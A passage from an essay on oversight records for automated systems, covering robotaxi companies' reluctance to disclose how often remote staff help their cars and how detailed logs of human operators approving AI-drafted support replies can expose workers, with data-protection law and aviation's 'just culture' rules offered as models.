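Markey's report doesn't give the companies' reasons for refusing to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, but there are some plausible ones. The figure is easy to misread. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of the driverless taxi company Cruise, said that remote staff assisted its cars 2–4% of the time, after the New York Times reported that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Both figures could be correct, but the second sounds much worse. Waymo's cars also sometimes request help they don't need, and a company under pressure to report fewer requests might make its cars request help less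 often even when they need it. Competitors could also learn something from the figure about how well a company's software handles city streets.

The figure could be misread, which is a reason to publish it with a common definition. A company that chooses its own definition may do what Presto did and count only the help that makes it look good. Regulators could require separate figures for requests sent, answers the car used, and minutes of remote driving, each per thousand miles. They could also publish crashes alongside these figures, so that a car that requests help and avoids an accident doesn't look worse than one that never requests help.

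Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding totals. How often the cars get remote help doesn't reveal how the software works, and people who share the road with these cars have no choice about taking part. If a company can show that a breakdown by city or type of junction would help its rivals, it could give the breakdown to the regulator in confidence.

### What a detailed log does to the operator

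Unlike disclosed totals, which expose companies, detailed logs mostly expose the companies' workers. A log that can show who promised a refund can also show how long an operator paused, how often she corrected herself and how many customers she handled in a morning. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, and an operator who expects that will approve drafts faster and read them less carefully.

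The AI Act gives operators little protection here. An employer must inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but a log of takeovers in an ordinary support chat wouldn't trigger that duty. General data protection law applies in Europe and Britain, because a record that identifies an operator is personal data even if it uses a label such as "operator-17" instead of her name.

The shop can limit the harm by keeping the list that matches codes to names separate from its records. Someone outside the operator's chain of command could hold the list and open it only for a specific incident. The shop is responsible to customers whether a human or the AI acted, so it can delete the list long before it deletes the refund records. Years later, it could still tell that a human had approved a payment.

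Less logging wouldn't necessarily be kinder to operators. The operator accused over the £9 needs a record of what her screen showed, how many chats she had open and whether the Cancel button worked, which a log of her clicks alone would leave out. The fairest log therefore records operators' working conditions at least as carefully as their actions.

Aviation offers a model for restricting the use of such records. American law bars federal investigators from publicly releasing cockpit voice recordings, but lets them publish relevant parts of a transcript. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines a "just culture" as one that doesn't punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. A shop could write the same distinction into its contracts, agreeing to improve the screen when an employee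 misses the socks and reserving dismissal for acts like secretly refunding a friend.

Operators should also be able to read their own entries and add a comment while they still remember the chat. The operator could write that the refund screen had no list of items. The shop could check that the same afternoon, but perhaps not after the next software update.
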